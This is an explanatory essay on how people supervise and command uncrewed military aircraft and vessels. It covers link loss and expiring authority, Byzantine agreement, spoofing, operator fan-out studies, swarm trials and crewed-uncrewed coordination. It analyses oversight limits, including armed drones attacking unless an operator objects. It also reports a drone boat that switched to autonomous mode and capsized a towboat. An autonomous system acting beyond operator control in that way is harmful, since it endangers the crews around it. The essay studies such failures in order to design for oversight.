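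Continuing without a link also requires a more capable machine. *A Survey of Medical Drones* (2026) says a drone needs onboard systems, prediction methods and backup plans to carry on safely after losing contact. The survey describes ways to restore the link by using some aircraft only as relays. In the sea search, one relay would reduce the search force by a sixth.

### Authority that expires

The officer can instead require the aircraft to stop searching unless they keep receiving permission to continue. Her ship sends a renewal every minute, and each one permits ten more minutes of searching. To recall the aircraft, she stops sending renewals. She should also send a recall message, since it will usually bring them home sooner, but an aircraft that doesn't receive it will still lose its permission to search within ten minutes of the last renewal.

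If the clocks and software work, a time limit loaded before take-off gives her common knowledge, which no number of recall messages could. This is consistent with the theorem. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that over an unreliable link, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any communication, and the time limit meets that condition.

The risk that ordinary interference will end a search depends on how long each permission lasts. At a 20% loss rate, the chance of missing ten particular renewals in a row is about one in ten million, so a permission that ends only after ten misses would almost never end by accident. If each permission lasted only two minutes, two missed renewals would end it, and any given pair would be lost 4% of the time, so the aircraft would repeatedly stop by accident. A longer permission avoids this but lets an aircraft continue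 for longer after a recall. With either setting, a jammer can end the search by blocking the channel for long enough.

Decision rights can expire at different times. An armed aircraft might lose its permission to attack after one minute without contact and its permission to search after ten, but always keep its permission to avoid a collision or fly home. The officer also has to decide where "home" is, because her ship will have moved.

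*Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) applies a similar limit to the age of information. In its simulation, a small aircraft returns to a moving ground vehicle. When communication drops briefly, the aircraft predicts the vehicle's movement. If its last information gets too old, a supervising program aborts the return, and the aircraft stays stable. The same kind of limit would suit a ship's position, since a prediction that is good for thirty seconds may be useless after an hour.

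### Jamming and the move to onboard functions

Remote control fails when the link does, so a force that expects jamming has reason to put more functions on the machine itself. In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links pilots use to steer small attack drones. The problem is often worst near the target, where a drone flies low and its signal is weak.

Engineers have responded to lost signals partly with software. In some drones, the pilot selects a target on a screen and the onboard computer keeps the drone on course if the picture breaks up. Other drones compare the ground below with stored images when satellite navigation fails. Both tasks used to require a person or an outside signal, but these drones can do them alone for a while.

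But both sides in the same war also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which radio jamming can't affect. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but if it holds, the pilot stays in control until the end of the flight. Jamming therefore makes radio control less useful, but autonomy isn't the only alternative.

Moving a function on board also doesn't have to transfer the right to make the related decision. A drone can steer itself toward a target that its pilot has chosen. But the pilot can't change his mind once the link has failed. If a civilian then walks into the camera's view, he can't call the drone off, and the software will stop only if someone has programmed it to stop in that situation.

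### A task force without satellites

People lose their links too, and how they cope depends heavily on preparation. *Art and Science of JADC2 Conceptualization from a Navy Perspective* (Nissen and Gallup, 2022) studies a fictitious American task force sent to deter a blockade of an island. JADC2, or joint all-domain command and control, is the Pentagon's effort to connect all its services. The task force has an aircraft carrier group, a second group of warships, a land-based air force wing and a force of Marines. Its commander coordinates them through a 24-hour cycle of briefings and revised orders.

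Nissen and Gallup then take away the satellites. The overall commander can no longer reach the commanders of the sea, air and land forces, and the two groups of warships can't reach each other. Ships within a group can still communicate, as can aircraft within line of sight of one another. The study then follows two versions of events.

In one version, the commanders expected to lose the satellites and planned for it in their intent, rules of engagement and alternative plans. Navy and Air Force pilots who meet in the same airspace exchange plans by radio and coordinate directly, which Nissen and Gallup class as edge C2. In the other version, nobody expected the loss. The pilots can still talk by radio, but they don't know clearly enough what they should achieve together. Trying to cooperate in shared airspace is too risky, so each service fights separately until the satellites return.

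The comparison is a good argument for preparation, but Nissen and Gallup reached both outcomes by analysing an invented scenario rather than testing them in an exercise. They also left many classified details out of the public report. All the units they analysed had crews.

A well-prepared commander writes his intent in two parts, one for when communications work and one for when they fail. This practice carries over particularly well to machines. An autonomous aircraft can store both parts and switch between them immediately, but it is less able than a human pilot to handle situations the instructions don't cover. Two pilots who meet unexpectedly can talk about anything, while two machines can exchange only what their software can express and interpret.

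The study's naval commanders also continue to act, presuming that their superior would not have objected. This stretches command by negation, because the superior never saw their reports. A captain who knows his admiral can judge how far to presume, but for an autonomous aircraft the officer has to set the limit beforehand, for example with an expiry time.

### The Byzantine generals

In the two generals problem, both generals are honest but the link is unreliable. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies the opposite case, in which every message arrives but some generals are traitors. A traitor represents any component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a system, whether because of sabotage or a faulty circuit.

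Suppose aircraft 3 reports the suspect boat's position. The other aircraft need to agree on what it reported and, if aircraft 3 is working properly, use the position it sent. With only three aircraft, one faulty machine can prevent this. For example, aircraft 1 might receive "north" from aircraft 3, while aircraft 2 relays that it received "south" from aircraft 3. Aircraft 1 cannot determine whether aircraft 3 sent two different reports or aircraft 2 is misreporting.

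A fourth aircraft solves the problem. Aircraft 1, 2 and 4 tell each other what they heard from aircraft 3, and each takes the majority. If aircraft 2 is faulty, aircraft 1 has "north" from aircraft 3, "north" via aircraft 4 and "south" via aircraft 2, so it goes north, and aircraft 4 does the same. If aircraft 3 is faulty and sends three different positions, the others all compare the same three reports, find no majority and fall back on the same default. Lamport and his co-authors made "retreat" the default for generals.

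In general, tolerating *m* faulty nodes takes at least 3*m* + 1 nodes when messages are unsigned. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, is no easier to reach than exact agreement. The officer's ship and her six aircraft make seven nodes, just enough to tolerate two faulty ones. If one aircraft crashes, the remaining six nodes can tolerate only one faulty node.

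This protection uses a lot of radio time. With the paper's method, four nodes need 9 messages to agree on a single report despite one faulty node, and seven nodes need 156 to withstand two. The method also relies on every message arriving, and the other nodes can't tell a failed link from a faulty node. Each jammed link can therefore use up part of the group's tolerance for faulty nodes, just when the radio can carry the fewest messages.

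### Signatures, spoofing and capture

Signed messages make agreement much easier. A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. Aircraft 2 can no longer invent a report from aircraft 3, because it can't produce aircraft 3's signature. If aircraft 3 signs two different positions, the others will see both signatures when they compare messages and know that it is at fault. Three nodes can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number, as long as the honest nodes can reach each other without going through a traitor. An expiry system needs signatures too, with a time on each renewal so that nobody can reuse an old one to extend a permission.

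A signature proves where a report came from but not that it is true. Lamport and colleagues note the same limit in their method, which can ensure only that every processor uses the same input, even if that input is meaningless. Signing reports therefore doesn't protect against spoofing, in which an enemy transmits a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. If false navigation signals shift the apparent position of all six aircraft by five kilometres, each will sign an accurate report of what its receiver shows, and all six will agree and keep to the wrong side of the boundary. More voting doesn't help when every aircraft has the same false information. The aircraft need to check their positions against a different kind of source, such as a radar view of the coast.

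An enemy who captures an aircraft may also get its key, so its signature can no longer be trusted. The officer can tell the other aircraft to ignore it, but her warning may not reach them. Keys should therefore expire, just as permission to search does. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) notes that a drone's emergency procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data. A drone with no link has to start the deletion itself, and a false alarm could erase an afternoon's search results.

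A commander can also limit the actions that one machine's messages can trigger. In a bundle auction, for example, a captured aircraft could win every strip by bidding highest and then search none of them, so the officer might cap the number of strips one aircraft may hold. She could let a single report trigger a check by a second aircraft, since a false report would waste only some fuel. Before diverting the convoy, she might require matching reports from two aircraft using different sensors. No number of reports, signed or unsigned, should allow the aircraft to cross the boundary on their own authority.

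## How many machines can one person command?

The officer spends time on every report she has to confirm and every plan she might want to object to, and she has to divide that time among all six aircraft. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively, and researchers usually estimate it from two measurements.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Suppose each aircraft can search for 10 minutes before it meets something it can't handle, such as a boat that fits none of its categories, and the officer takes 2 minutes to sort this out. In the 10 minutes that one aircraft flies unattended, she can help five others, so she can supervise six in all:

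fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives the same result from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which here is 2 minutes in every 12, or a sixth. Fan-out is the inverse of that share, which is six.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock. The same robot stops sooner on rockier ground. A designer could lengthen its neglect time by slowing it down, but it would then take longer to reach its destination. A cleverer robot doesn't always free up the operator's attention. One that took its orders in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing those orders could use up all the time the operator gained.

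Neglect time is also hard to measure. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) describes placing simulated robots at random and timing how long they kept going. The times were consistently too high because people redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and often gave them short, safe goals when they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to timing how long a robot made progress before it stopped or received a new command, and divided that time by the interaction time. A car makes progress almost only while somebody is steering it, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive one car.

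### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the person responds the moment a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft waits 1 minute for the officer, the result falls from 6 to about 4.3 (10 ÷ 3 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many machines someone will manage.

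A machine may wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. To compare these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operators changed routes when threats appeared and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

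An aircraft waited 35 seconds on average when it had to queue and 264 seconds when the operator had overlooked it. Overlooked problems accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four decision aids the operator had.

One of the aids predicted when the operator would be busy and suggested changes to the schedule. It did harm, because the people who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Another version armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The estimated fan-out still fell by 36%, even though the automation should have left operators plenty of time to watch for trouble.

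These percentages are rough because only three people used each decision aid, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Participants all supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether people could handle the number the formula gave them. Its more useful result is that operators lost far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to queues, and a faster menu wouldn't recover the time lost to unnoticed problems.

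### Requests that arrive together

Under the basic formula, an officer with six aircraft is busy every second, and this works only if the aircraft need her at exact two-minute intervals. A standard queueing model relaxes this assumption by letting both times vary at random around their averages of 10 minutes and 2 minutes.

| Aircraft | Share of the time the officer is busy | Average wait for her attention | Average number working acceptably alone |
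|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 20 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1 minute 18 seconds | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5 minutes 12 seconds | 4.6 |

Going from six aircraft to eight nearly doubles the wait and adds the work of little more than half an aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, the officer passes that point with her fifth aircraft. The model is optimistic because it assumes she notices every request immediately and never has to remind herself what an aircraft was doing.

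It also treats the aircraft as independent, and so do both fan-out formulas. But in the sea search, one event can produce several requests. When aircraft 3 finds the suspect boat, somebody has to confirm the match, decide who covers the rest of strip 3, and choose a relief before aircraft 3 runs low on fuel. These decisions arrive together and affect each other, so the officer can't deal with them one aircraft at a time. Machines can also get in each other's way. Olsen and Goodrich point out that if many robots start in the same corner, extra robots add nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare.

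Dependence among the aircraft can also help. If they divide the strips among themselves, the officer can redirect all six with one order and spend the interaction time only once. Fan-out for a group that coordinates well could then be far above six. It would drop sharply when the coordination failed, because she would have to sort out six aircraft separately.

### The OFFSET trials

DARPA tested how many machines one person could command in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. The programme began in 2017 with the idea that small infantry units would use large teams of air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a complete system. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of one of these systems, describes the goal of having a single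 operator command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. In November 2021, the two teams brought over 300 vehicles to a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, for the final trial.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the Raytheon team at that trial and answered "Yes!" The team's robots were small commercial drones and rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. It fielded up to 139 drones and 44 rovers, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles that the commander could direct in the same way.

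The commander stood in a concrete building, out of sight of the town, and viewed a three-dimensional model of it through a virtual-reality headset. Before each session, the team prepared a mission plan with several phases. The commander started each phase and added "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. These tactics are the predefined plays described earlier. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* The vehicles planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could signal for a replacement.

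Printed tags around the town stood for civilians, enemies, bombs and other things to find. The drones were designed to read these tags easily, so the trial avoided the difficulty of telling a fighter from a bystander.

### What the hundred-robot study measured

Adams and her co-authors collected data during twelve sessions, four of which used only simulated vehicles because of rain. The commander wore a microphone that recorded speech and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload and 25 or less as too little to do. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

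Of the 12,181 scores, 377 (3.1%) reached overload and none fell low enough to count as underload. The paper gives 3.2% for overload, apparently from dividing by the number of normal scores instead of the total. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

The score has some large gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different supervisory task, although watching the display was a large part of the job. They replaced missing readings from the noise meter, which kept failing, with random values in a plausible range. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical work. These problems bias the score in different directions, so the true rate of overload could be higher or lower than 3.1%.

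The two commanders were not typical users either, since both had helped to develop the system and each used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people told the commander which tactics to issue, watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the program that passed orders to the vehicles. One person could supervise the swarm, but a much larger team operated it, and a team leader made some of the command decisions.

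The "100 robots" figure also needs qualification. Adams says in the interview that the team deployed over a hundred vehicles at the same time. In the session that the paper describes in most detail, on 16 November, the commander used 103 different vehicles over two hours. Only 91 real vehicles were available, so some of the 103 must have been simulated. The next day more than 100 vehicles were active at once, but all of them were simulated.

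Workload depended on more than the number of machines. The longest overload came on 17 November, when the radio network had failed and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was creating orders by hand and could not get them to work. On 16 November, workload scores reached overload 16% of the time while important visitors watched the team launch everything it could, and under 5% of the time after they left. The commander had tried to clear traffic jams over the launch area early instead of letting the drones resolve them.

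*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, a 2023 study of the same team's vehicles, examines that crowding as a separate problem, because the vehicles had to share a small launch area. A fan-out formula leaves out this kind of dependence between machines.

The study is good evidence that one trained person can use prepared plans to direct a very large swarm for a few hours, with brief overloads. It measured how hard the commanders worked, but not how many tags they found or missed. Adams fairly calls the result a first step. The size of a swarm can also change during a mission, as it did each time the tags "neutralised" a batch of drones. A later paper, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), examines this variation.

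### Three drones with live warheads

In early 2026 the Pentagon publicised a test with far fewer machines, but with live munitions. According to CHIP, a Polish technology magazine, the department released a video of one soldier overseeing three small drones as they attacked three separate targets at the same time at an American range. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a project under the department's strategy for speeding up its use of artificial intelligence. CHIP reported that this was probably the first documented live attack in which one person directed several drones.

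The claims about the software are separate from the event in the video. Auterion supplied the software, a program called Nemyx that runs on every drone. Nemyx is supposed to let the drones divide up their attacks according to set priorities, and to keep each drone on its task if it loses contact with the operator. CHIP gives no results for either function under jamming. It also reports Auterion's hopes for its own product. The company expected a swarm running Nemyx to fight in Ukraine within months, and thought American forces might field it before the end of 2026.

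The test used three drones, fewer than the four that each person supervised in the 2008 simulation, so it doesn't raise the known limit on fan-out. It did involve real flight and real explosives. Its value as evidence about supervising attacks depends on whether the soldier studied and approved each target separately or approved one plan for all three drones before take-off. CHIP describes him as a mission commander giving general orders, which could mean either.

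As Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says, the test shows that the customer trusts the software enough to put live warheads on drones that nobody is steering directly. But that trust is only useful if the drones are reliable, and one successful attack on a range is weak evidence about how often they would hit the wrong thing.

### Assigning, monitoring and approving

The trials involve three different jobs, and a person who can do one of them for a hundred machines may be able to do another for only a few.

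A commander spends time on each order, however many machines receive it. On 16 November, one OFFSET commander prepared a single tactic meant for nearly sixty vehicles. According to Adams, starting a prepared plan barely affected workload, while adjusting a new tactic raised it until the commander sent the order. The limit is therefore the number of different orders a person can compose in a minute, and that number is much lower if the person has to pick the vehicles individually.

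Monitoring time grows with the number of problems, so a hundred aircraft that sweep without trouble may be easier to supervise than ten that keep getting lost. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often they go wrong and how clearly the display shows it. The 2008 experiment suggests that people reach this limit before they feel busy.

Approving the use of force takes time for each target, and grouping the machines doesn't help unless the operator approves targets without looking at them. Suppose a hundred armed drones each find a possible target every 10 minutes. Their operator receives ten requests a minute, so she has 6 seconds for each. If a proper look takes 30 seconds, she can handle two requests a minute, which is enough for 20 drones if she does nothing else.

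The effect of overload depends on whether the drones attack when the operator doesn't respond. If each attack needs her approval, eight of the ten requests each minute go unanswered and those drones don't attack. If the drones attack unless she objects within 30 seconds, as in the most automated version of the 2008 experiment, the same eight attacks go ahead without review. In both cases one person nominally supervises a hundred drones. Whatever the law requires, a force that reports its fan-out for armed machines should also report how many seconds the operator had for each target.

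Scharre suggests dividing the work when one person can't handle it all. One controller could watch the health of the vehicles, another could set their goals, and a third could approve risky actions such as the use of force. Problems such as flat batteries would then not interrupt the approver. But the approver would also know less about what the swarm is doing and why, which may matter when judging a target.

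In its last session, the Raytheon team split the town between two commanders, one for the west and one for the east. The researchers recorded only the western commander's workload, which never reached overload. They credit the second commander and the clear boundary. But the radio network failed repeatedly that afternoon, and for long stretches there were few vehicles to command. Towards the end, both commanders were sending vehicles to the east side. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent, so they had to coordinate by talking.

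### Trusting too much, too little, and taking over

A supervisor may misjudge how long a machine can manage alone. Suppose the officer's aircraft can manage for 10 minutes. If she trusts them for only 5, she interrupts them early, and her fan-out is 5 ÷ 2 + 1, or 3.5. If she trusts them for 15 and nothing alerts her sooner, each one waits 5 minutes in trouble before she looks, and her fan-out is 10 ÷ (2 + 5) + 1, or about 2.4. In this example, trusting the aircraft too much reduces her fan-out more than trusting them too little, and it is harder to notice because she feels less busy.

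One OFFSET commander described how distrusting the software that chose vehicles added to their workload. In sessions that mixed real and simulated drones, the software could assign either kind. A real drone taking off by mistake could have injured the safety crew, so the commander had orders to launch only simulated ones. This meant picking vehicles by hand, and the commander told the researchers that this kind of work left them "red lined". The commander was right not to trust the software, but an interface that let them exclude the real drones with one command would have made it safe to trust again.

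The evidence on too much trust is less direct. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency as well as overwork, and a 2018 review, *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, reports that people perform worse under both very low and very high workloads. In the 2008 experiment, the researchers recorded an overlooked problem when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. This could equally reflect misplaced trust, confusion or a badly designed screen, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish them.

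After noticing a problem, an operator still has several things to do to take over. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part of that time. Cummings and Mitchell could see when an operator selected an aircraft, but not when the operator understood its situation again, so they could not measure how long the recall took.

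Neither study tested a long, quiet watch. The 2008 sessions lasted half an hour and contained at least seven events each. The OFFSET commanders worked for up to three and a half hours, but they were never idle enough for the software to record underload. On 16 November the commander's fatigue rating still rose from 2 out of 7 to 5 over two hours. A search at sea could easily be duller than either. The officer might watch six aircraft sweep empty water all afternoon and then have a minute or two to decide what an empty deck means.

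Designers can reduce how much depends on that minute. An aircraft that asks for help can send the last few minutes of its track, the image that caused the problem and the options it can carry out, so that the officer doesn't have to reconstruct them. The officer could also practise on occasional false contacts during a real search. The crew could record how long she takes to respond in the first and fifth hours, and her captain would learn more about her fan-out from comparing those times than from either formula.

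## Why is it hard for crewed and uncrewed units to work together?

So far, only the six uncrewed search aircraft have been in the air. If the officer also sends a crewed helicopter to inspect a boat, the pilot has to avoid the uncrewed aircraft and may have to work with one of them on the same contact. How hard this is depends largely on interdependence, the degree to which one unit's work depends on what another does.

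### Four levels of interdependence

The sociologist James Thompson described three levels of interdependence in 1967. Nissen and Place (2014), in *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, added a fourth for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly together.

| Level | In the sea search | How the units coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each aircraft searches its own strip | A fixed rule keeps them apart |
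| Sequential | One aircraft's radar sweep tells another where to point its camera | A plan or timetable |
| Reciprocal | Two uncrewed aircraft track the same boat in the same airspace | Frequent messages and constant adjustment |
| Integrated | The helicopter and an uncrewed aircraft track the boat together | The same, but between two organisations with different habits |

Each level of interdependence keeps the demands of the previous ones and adds more. Nissen and Place compare reciprocal interdependence to surgery. The surgeon and the nurse can't foresee everything, so they have to watch each other and adjust as they go.

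### The Nissen and Place simulation

Nissen and Place simulated two aircraft on a planned 24-hour surveillance mission at sea. The aircraft had to fly to an area, find and track vessels there, and return. Those that couldn't stay up for 24 hours flew in relays. Nissen and Place also varied the aircraft's autonomy across six degrees they adapted from a scale for self-driving cars.

| Degree | Who flies the aircraft and works its sensors | Aircraft in the simulation |
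|---|---|---|
| 0 | A crew on board | F/A-18 jet, MH-60 helicopter |
| 1 | A remote crew | ScanEagle |
| 2 | The aircraft flies a programmed route, and a remote crew works the sensors | FireScout |
| 3 | The aircraft does both, as programmed | Triton |
| 4 | The aircraft chooses its own route and sensor targets, but less well than a crew would | Hypothetical |
| 5 | The same, at least as well as a crew would | Hypothetical |

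Six degrees and four levels give 24 combinations. Some of these could involve different ships or aircraft, so Nissen and Place built more than 36 models and ran each 50 times. They don't discuss sequential interdependence separately in their results because it hardly differed from pooled interdependence on this mission.

The POWer program represents an organisation as a set of people, each with certain skills and an in-tray of tasks to work through. Some tasks produce an "exception", such as a mistake or a question that only a superior can answer. The exception then waits in the superior's in-tray. The program adds up the time people spend doing the tasks, coordinating, waiting and correcting mistakes.

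With the two aircraft in separate airspace, crewed aircraft needed about 30 hours to finish the mission, the drones of 2014 about 34, and the hypothetical drones about 30. Coordination took 13 to 15 person-hours for the crewed aircraft and the FireScout, but only 3 to 4 for the other drones. Endurance and crew size explain this difference better than autonomy does. An F/A-18 can stay up for about an hour and a half, so the mission takes 16 flights, and somebody has to schedule every take-off, landing and rest period. A ScanEagle can stay up for the full 24 hours. The FireScout is more autonomous than the ScanEagle, but it needs six flights and a crew of three, and it took more than five times as much coordination.

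Sharing airspace made the mission longer. Two crewed aircraft took 33 hours together and two 2014 drones took about 45, while a crewed aircraft paired with one of those drones took 61 to 70. "Mission risk" here means the effort needed to fix the remaining mistakes between different parts of the organisation, as a share of the cost of the work, not the chance that the mission fails. It was between 26% and 39% for pairs in separate airspace and between 70% and 75% for mixed pairs.

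### Questions that wait for a superior

Nissen and Place partly blame the naval hierarchy. In their example, two helicopters fly from different ships, one from a destroyer and the other from a littoral combat ship, a smaller warship. Each crew answers to its own ship, and the lowest commander with authority over both is the commander of the whole task group. A crewed and an uncrewed aircraft can be even further from a common superior. In the simulation, the F/A-18 belongs to the carrier's air wing, while the land-based Triton answers to the task force commander, two levels above the wing. If the F/A-18 pilot and the Triton's crew disagree about who should follow a boat, nobody below the task force commander can settle it.

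Questions like this pile up in the mixed pairs, where the longest backlog in anyone's in-tray reached 10 to 27 hours of work, compared with one or two hours for pairs in separate airspace. Each late answer also delays the work that depends on it, while new questions keep arriving.

This account of how a navy works is plausible, but the simulation's own results give little support to the part about hierarchy. When an F/A-18 and the most advanced drone both flew from the carrier, the mission took about 45 hours and the risk was 72%. When the drone flew from a destroyer instead, the mission still took about 45 hours and the risk was 70%. A helicopter paired with the slightly less advanced drone showed the same pattern. If the distance to a common superior were the main problem, the pairs on one ship should have done clearly better.

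### What Nissen and Place put into the model

Nissen and Place chose the settings that produced most of these differences. They gave the drone crews of 2014 "low" aviation skill and the crews of piloted aircraft "medium", because drone crews had had less practice. Lower skill leads to more mistakes in the model, which largely explains why the 2014 drones took 34 hours instead of 30. They gave the hypothetical drones medium or high skill, so those drones finished about as quickly as crewed aircraft. The assumption about crews in 2014 may well be right, but the simulation can't confirm it. Nissen and Place also defined a degree 4 drone as less capable than a crewed aircraft but gave it the same skill setting, and in separate airspace it finished the mission in almost exactly the same time.

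The mission-risk figure depends even more on the settings. For mixed pairs, Nissen and Place lowered the crews' experience of the task and of working together. They raised the chance that a task would require communication from 50% to 90%, and the chance of a distraction from 5% to 20%. They also applied these settings to pairs that weren't mixed, and the results for aircraft flying from destroyers show how much of the effect came from the settings alone.

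| Pair, all with the settings for mixed teams | Time to complete the mission | Mission risk | Longest backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two MH-60 helicopters | 45.4 hours | 72% | 21.5 hours |
| Two ScanEagles | 62.4 hours | 53% | 13.8 hours |
| One of each | 69.6 hours | 75% | 27.2 hours |

The doubling in mission risk comes from pairing crews who barely know each other or the task, must communicate constantly and keep getting interrupted. Putting a machine next to a person isn't the cause, since two crewed helicopters had almost the same risk as a helicopter and a drone. The mix did slow this particular pair down, but a helicopter and a FireScout took 61 hours, about the same as two FireScouts.

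Crews can gain experience of each other through joint training. Nissen and Place mention a Navy squadron, HSM-35, that trained the same people to operate and maintain both the MH-60 and the FireScout, which is nearly the opposite of creating a separate drone branch. They also point out that aviators who fly have higher status aboard ship than those who steer drones from a console, and joint training might reduce that difference too. In the model, crews with more experience of each other would presumably make fewer mistakes, but Nissen and Place don't report a run that tests this separately.

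They conclude instead that the military should consider redesigning its C2 organisation, perhaps to make it looser and more collaborative. But they kept the same hierarchy of commanders throughout and left other organisations for later work, so they had no redesign to compare it with. Their settings for shared airspace already assumed little centralisation and few formal rules, and the mixed pairs still did badly. A useful follow-up would change one thing at a time, first putting both crews under one commander and then giving them months of joint training, to see which shortens the backlog more.

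Nissen and Place also infer that uncrewed missions need more C2 staff than crewed ones. Their figures for delay and mistakes support this, but the uncrewed ScanEagle and Triton needed far less coordination than any crewed aircraft.

Two other modelling choices limit how far the results apply. POWer was built for projects that last much longer than a day, so Nissen and Place entered task durations in days and divided the results by ten to get hours. They also modelled only two aircraft at a time, which have one working relationship, whereas the officer's six aircraft and a helicopter have 21. Nissen and Place expect larger groups to strain the organisation further, which seems right if the helicopter's crew has to deal with each aircraft separately. But if the six aircraft coordinate well among themselves, the crew could deal with them as a single unit.

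### Keeping crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep the aircraft in separate airspace. This was especially important for the drones that Nissen and Place studied, because the ScanEagle, FireScout and Triton couldn't sense other aircraft in flight and their remote crews had to do it for them. Two pilots in crewed aircraft, by contrast, can usually see each other and turn away without consulting anyone.

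An officer might keep uncrewed aircraft above 600 metres and a helicopter below 300. This is easy to follow until an uncrewed aircraft loses its link and descends through the helicopter's layer on its way home. If the helicopter is flying at 140 knots and meets a 60-knot aircraft head-on, they approach each other at about 100 metres per second, so a pilot who spots the small aircraft a kilometre away has about ten seconds to avoid it. The rule for a lost link therefore has to specify a route and a height as well as a destination, and the helicopter pilot has to know them.

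When the helicopter and an uncrewed aircraft need to work on the same boat, they can often take turns, which changes their interdependence from reciprocal to sequential. The uncrewed aircraft watches the boat until the helicopter is close, then flies five kilometres away, which takes less than three minutes at 60 knots. As when two aircraft swapped strips, the helicopter enters the area only after hearing that the uncrewed aircraft has left. Taking turns doesn't work when aircraft have to act at the same moment, such as when defending each other from an attack.

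### Friendly fire

Separate airspace prevents collisions, but it doesn't stop a ship from firing on friendly aircraft. In December 2024, a cruiser in the USS *Harry S. Truman*'s carrier group fired on a friendly aircraft and nearly hit another. The U.S. Navy found that a lack of cohesion across the group contributed to the misidentification. The cruiser and the jets all had human crews, so the incident isn't evidence about drones, but it shows that this mistake can happen even between units of the same navy that are deployed together.

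Uncrewed aircraft give a ship's crew many more things to identify. Suppose the crew has a 2% chance of misidentifying each friendly aircraft. With two crewed aircraft in the air, the chance of at least one mistake is about 4%. With 30 uncrewed aircraft as well, it is about 48%. Most of those mistakes would destroy a drone without killing anyone, and a navy might accept that. But sailors who spend an afternoon shooting at small unidentified aircraft may become quicker to fire, and the risk to each crewed aircraft would then rise above 2%. The problem would be worse if the enemy flew similar drones, because hesitating would be dangerous too.

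An aircraft can transmit a signal that identifies it as friendly, but an enemy may use the signal to find it. It can instead keep to a planned route that the ship's gunners know. Keeping to a route conflicts with letting the aircraft divide the work among themselves, because an aircraft that wins another strip in an auction leaves its planned route. The gunners then need the result of the auction as soon as the aircraft receive it.

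### The U.S. Navy's drone-boat tests

Uncrewed vessels were tested off California in 2025 as part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones and the software to control them. On 23 June, one that was under tow overturned a crewed support boat in Channel Islands Harbor Marina, according to a Navy statement in DefenseScoop.

Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) gives a fuller account, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing the drones out of the harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. One drone, running software from the defence company L3Harris, suddenly switched into autonomous mode. The software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which was impossible on a tow rope. The drone sped up, slowed down and swerved from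 side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Then it turned back towards the towboat. A second captain drove his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. The episode lasted three minutes.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the safety lock. L3Harris said the operator wasn't one of its employees. The drones now have a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

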